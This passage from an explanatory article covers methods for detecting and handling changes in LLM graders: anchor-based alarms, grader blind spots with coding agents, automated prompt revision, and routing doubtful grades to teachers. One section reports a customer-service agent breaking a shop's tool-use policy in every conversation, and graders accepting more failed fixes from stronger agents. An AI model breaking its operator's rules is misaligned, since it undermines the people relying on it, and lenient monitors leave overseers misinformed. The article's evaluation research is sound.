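| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.76 |

If this pattern kept repeating, the wealth would pass 20 at the 26th anchor, after about 130 product answers. With five criteria, the alarm level would be 100, which the wealth would reach after 41 anchors. The actual method usually stakes less than the maximum, because at the maximum stake a single anchor that the teachers scored 1 and the grader scored 5 would reduce the wealth in this example to zero.

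A stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound before the anchor alarm. The team therefore waits for a guard window of $W$ answers before it blames the product. There are three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| None | Neither alarm sounds |
| Judge (the grader changed) | The anchor alarm sounds alone, first, or within $W$ answers of the product alarm |
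| System (the product changed) | The product alarm sounds, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within $W$ answers |

If the product alarm sounds at answer 900 and the anchor alarm at answer 1,050, the verdict is "system" with a window of 50 and "judge" with a window of 300. When both the product and the grader have changed, the method is meant to return "judge", because the team can't trust the product's scores until it has dealt with the grader.

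### Two real changes to a grader

Yitao Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. The change came at answer 300, and each test had 60 runs.

The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score by up to 0.07 on most criteria. The anchor alarm sounded in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, apparently because two alarms came before the change. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 answers, the alarm sounded in only 4 of the 60 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the alarm detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the full set of 200 anchors.

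The method never attributed the effects of the version change to the product, but as Yitao Li points out, this was partly guaranteed. The product alarm responds only to falling scores, and the new version of the grader was more lenient.

The second change was to the prompt template, while the model stayed the same. The new template included instructions to keep the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The average helpfulness score fell by 0.15 and only 45% of the helpfulness scores stayed the same, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.90.

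This edit could set off the product alarm, so it is the better test of the guard window. In half of the 120 runs, the product got worse at the same time. With a window of 300 answers, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 runs and wrongly identified the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it was right in only 91. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, it was right in all 120 runs with the 300-answer window.

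With too few anchors, the method can reach a definite but wrong conclusion. When the grader's scores dropped by a quarter of the scale and the team had only 50 anchors, checked after every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

The experiments also included a common alternative, in which the software repeats an ordinary z-test on recent anchors whenever a new score arrives. On streams in which nothing changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, compared with 3% for the bets. Each test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a stream of this length allows up to 240 tests. The Page–Hinkley test, a more careful classical method, had a false-alarm rate of 8%. It caught the stricter prompt in 65% of runs and the version change in 8%, while the bets caught each in 97%.

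A team editing its own template knows when the change will happen, so it can detect the effect by re-scoring all the anchors at once instead of monitoring continuously. This took only 20 essays for most of the version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

### What fixed anchors can't reveal

The anchors never change, so they can't show how the grader handles new kinds of answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how much they can miss. Three graders judged code written by 35 configurations of one coding agent, which used different models to fix the same 250 software problems. Li compared their judgments with whether the fixed program passed its tests.

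The graders and their template stayed the same throughout, but their error rates depended heavily on which agent had written the code. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent. All three graders tended to accept more failed fixes from more capable agents, even on the same problems. An anchor set built from an older agent's work would have shown no change in error rates.

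A grader's error rates measured on an old version can be wrong for the new one. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, the graders' raw verdicts misjudged the difference in success rate by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the sensitivity and specificity from the old one increased the error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction divides by Youden's index $J$, which was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 for these graders, so it magnified the errors about three to five times.

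The tests are an imperfect reference. Another model reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the graders had accepted, and it disputed 23% of the test results. It didn't dispute them more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

A grader can also apply a rule that the reference ignores. In a test with customer-service agents for a shop, the reference checked only whether the final database was correct. By that measure, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts it was 18 points above. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of the cases where it rejected a Claude conversation that the reference had passed.

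The remedy is to label current answers from both versions. In the coding comparisons, labels on 80 tasks alone gave a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and combining them with the grader's verdicts reduced it to 7.1. The grader therefore saved very little human work there.

### Revising the prompt when the items change

If agreement falls because the answers have changed, the team may need a different template. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested software that repeatedly revises the grader's prompt without changing the underlying model. The grader, either GPT-5.4-nano or Gemma 4, scored streams of 500 turns from conversations with shopping chatbots. After each turn, the software received a human score from 1 to 5. The distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

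| Procedure | How it revises the prompt |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model studies past errors and rewrites the prompt, and the software keeps versions that do well on different groups of cases |
| SIMBA | Adds rules or worked examples drawn from past cases |
| Rubric Synthesis | A stronger model writes 12 new rubrics, and the software keeps the best of these and the current one |
| Simulated annealing | Adds, removes or replaces one worked example at a time, sometimes accepting a worse set to avoid getting stuck |
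| TPE | Chooses worked examples with a statistical model of which sets have worked well |

The software could also run several procedures in sequence. It revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, so the first revision that could respond to the new kind of stream came after 51 turns of it. The table shows how much the revised prompt reduced the grader's average error compared with the original prompt. Negative figures mean the revised prompt was worse.

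| Grader, procedure and stream | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SIMBA, first stream type | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE, first stream type | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis, first stream type | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis, second stream type | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |

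By the end, all 12 combinations of grader and procedure again did better than the original prompt, but most by less than before the change. Rubric Synthesis had apparently fitted its prompts closely to the earlier turns.

The worst result, −106%, came after a revision that was supposed to help, probably because of how the software selected prompts. At turn 265, it compared candidate prompts on turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. At turn 417, half of the comparison set came from after the change, and performance recovered. A team that revises a template because its answers have changed should compare the candidates on recent labelled answers.

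Revising sooner also helped in a smaller test with the GPT grader on the first stream type. The software started a revision whenever the average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4, and the overall error fell from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis. This required more revisions, and each one costs money.

A revision that fixes new failures may also cause errors on cases the grader used to grade correctly. Kleinkop and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it, since they never re-scored the earlier turns with the later prompts. They cite Commey (2026), *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a small case study of prompt changes that look like general improvements. Commey recommends keeping a fixed test set, a record of prompt versions and a sample of human labels. For a grader, the fixed test set should include old cases it graded correctly, so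 that the team can check them after every revision.

The original prompt was also easy to improve on. It asked only about bias, but the human score averaged ratings for bias, toxicity and personalization. It told the grader to score each response relative to the others, although the template had a slot for only one response. Some of the gain probably came from fixing these flaws. Kleinkop and colleagues didn't compare their procedures with a simple numerical correction, which might have achieved part of the gain at far lower cost. A team with an immediate human score for every answer wouldn't need a grader, and they acknowledge that real feedback is slower and less complete than in their experiments.

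### Sending doubtful answers to people

A team can also accept the grader's marks only for answers it grades consistently. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark pupils' answers to science questions ten times each. They kept the grade if enough of the ten verdicts agreed and otherwise sent the answer to a person.

| Labels | Required agreement between runs | Answers graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
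|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the stricter rule sent another 12.6% of the answers to people. The model had been right on only about half of these, so they were worth reviewing. But all ten runs still gave the same wrong grade to roughly 16 of every 100 answers.

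With five categories, the method did little better than withdrawing answers at random. The stricter rule withdrew 42% of the answers the model had graded under the looser rule and removed 49% of its errors. An edit to the template may change how consistent the grader is, so the team would have to check again how many answers go to people.

### A procedure for a template edit

These methods could form a procedure for deciding whether to adopt an edited template, but the studies tested only parts of it, mostly on changes other than template edits.

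| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the old human labels still fit the new rubric | Inference from studies of how people respond to changed instructions |
| 2. Score the same anchors with the old and new templates, twice each | Tested for new model versions in *LLM Judges as Raters* and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, and in a continuous form for a stricter prompt by Yitao Li |
| 3. Compare the verdicts item by item and allow for repeat noise | Tested as a way to measure the effect of rewording, but not as a rule for accepting edits |
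| 4. Estimate sensitivity and specificity again | Simulations support the correction formula, and its use for a new template follows from the algebra |
| 5. Keep, recalibrate or reject | *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested the diagnosis behind a similar rule on two pairs of models, so its use for templates is an inference |
| 6. Label a sample of current answers | Jiapeng Li tested this for new versions of agents, so its use for templates is an inference |

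Suppose the team behind the science grader shortens its rubric without meaning to change the standard. The teachers confirm that they would mark a few dozen answers the same way under both versions, so the old labels remain valid.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests 30 to 50 anchors for simple labels and describes this as enough to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa. That seems too optimistic, because with 50 balanced labels a single changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.04. The paper also recommends deliberately including borderline items. These help reveal a change, but sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a random sample.

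The team uses 200 randomly chosen answers that played no part in writing the new rubric. Two runs of the old template differ on 6 verdicts and two runs of the new one on 8, while the old and new templates differ on 26. The edit therefore changed about 19 verdicts beyond the usual noise. Here are the results by the teachers' marks:

| Old template → new template | 120 answers the teachers passed | 80 answers the teachers failed |
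|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 97 | 5 |
| Pass → fail | 11 | 11 |
| Fail → pass | 1 | 3 |
| Fail → fail | 11 | 61 |

Agreement with the teachers falls only from 86% to 85%, because 14 verdicts become wrong and 12 become right. But 22 of the 26 changes are from pass to fail, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If the new template passes 53% of the unmarked answers, correcting for that template's own error rates gives a true pass rate of 60%.

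The team should set its decision rule before it sees these results:

- It keeps the edit and the old correction if the verdicts hardly change beyond repeat noise and neither error rate has clearly moved.
- It adopts the edit with a new correction if the grader has become stricter or more lenient but agreement has stayed within a set limit.
- It rejects the edit if agreement has fallen too far, if many verdicts have become unreadable, or if the grader now does worse on a kind of answer that matters.

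If the team only reports overall pass rates, this result suggests using a new correction. But the evidence on agreement is still weak, because the loss of 1 point has a margin of error of 5 points, so the true loss could be as large as 6. If the team can accept a loss of at most 5 points, it needs more labels, and the most useful would be for unmarked answers on which the two templates disagree.

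If each verdict decides a pupil's grade, the team should reject the edit, because the teachers had passed half of the 22 newly failed answers.

Before adopting the new template for pass rates, the team has the teachers mark a random sample of recent answers. If the grader's error rates on that sample differ clearly from those on the anchors, the correction should use the rates from the recent sample. The team also keeps the old template's scores and starts a new trend line, because the fall from 62% to 53% comes from the new template.
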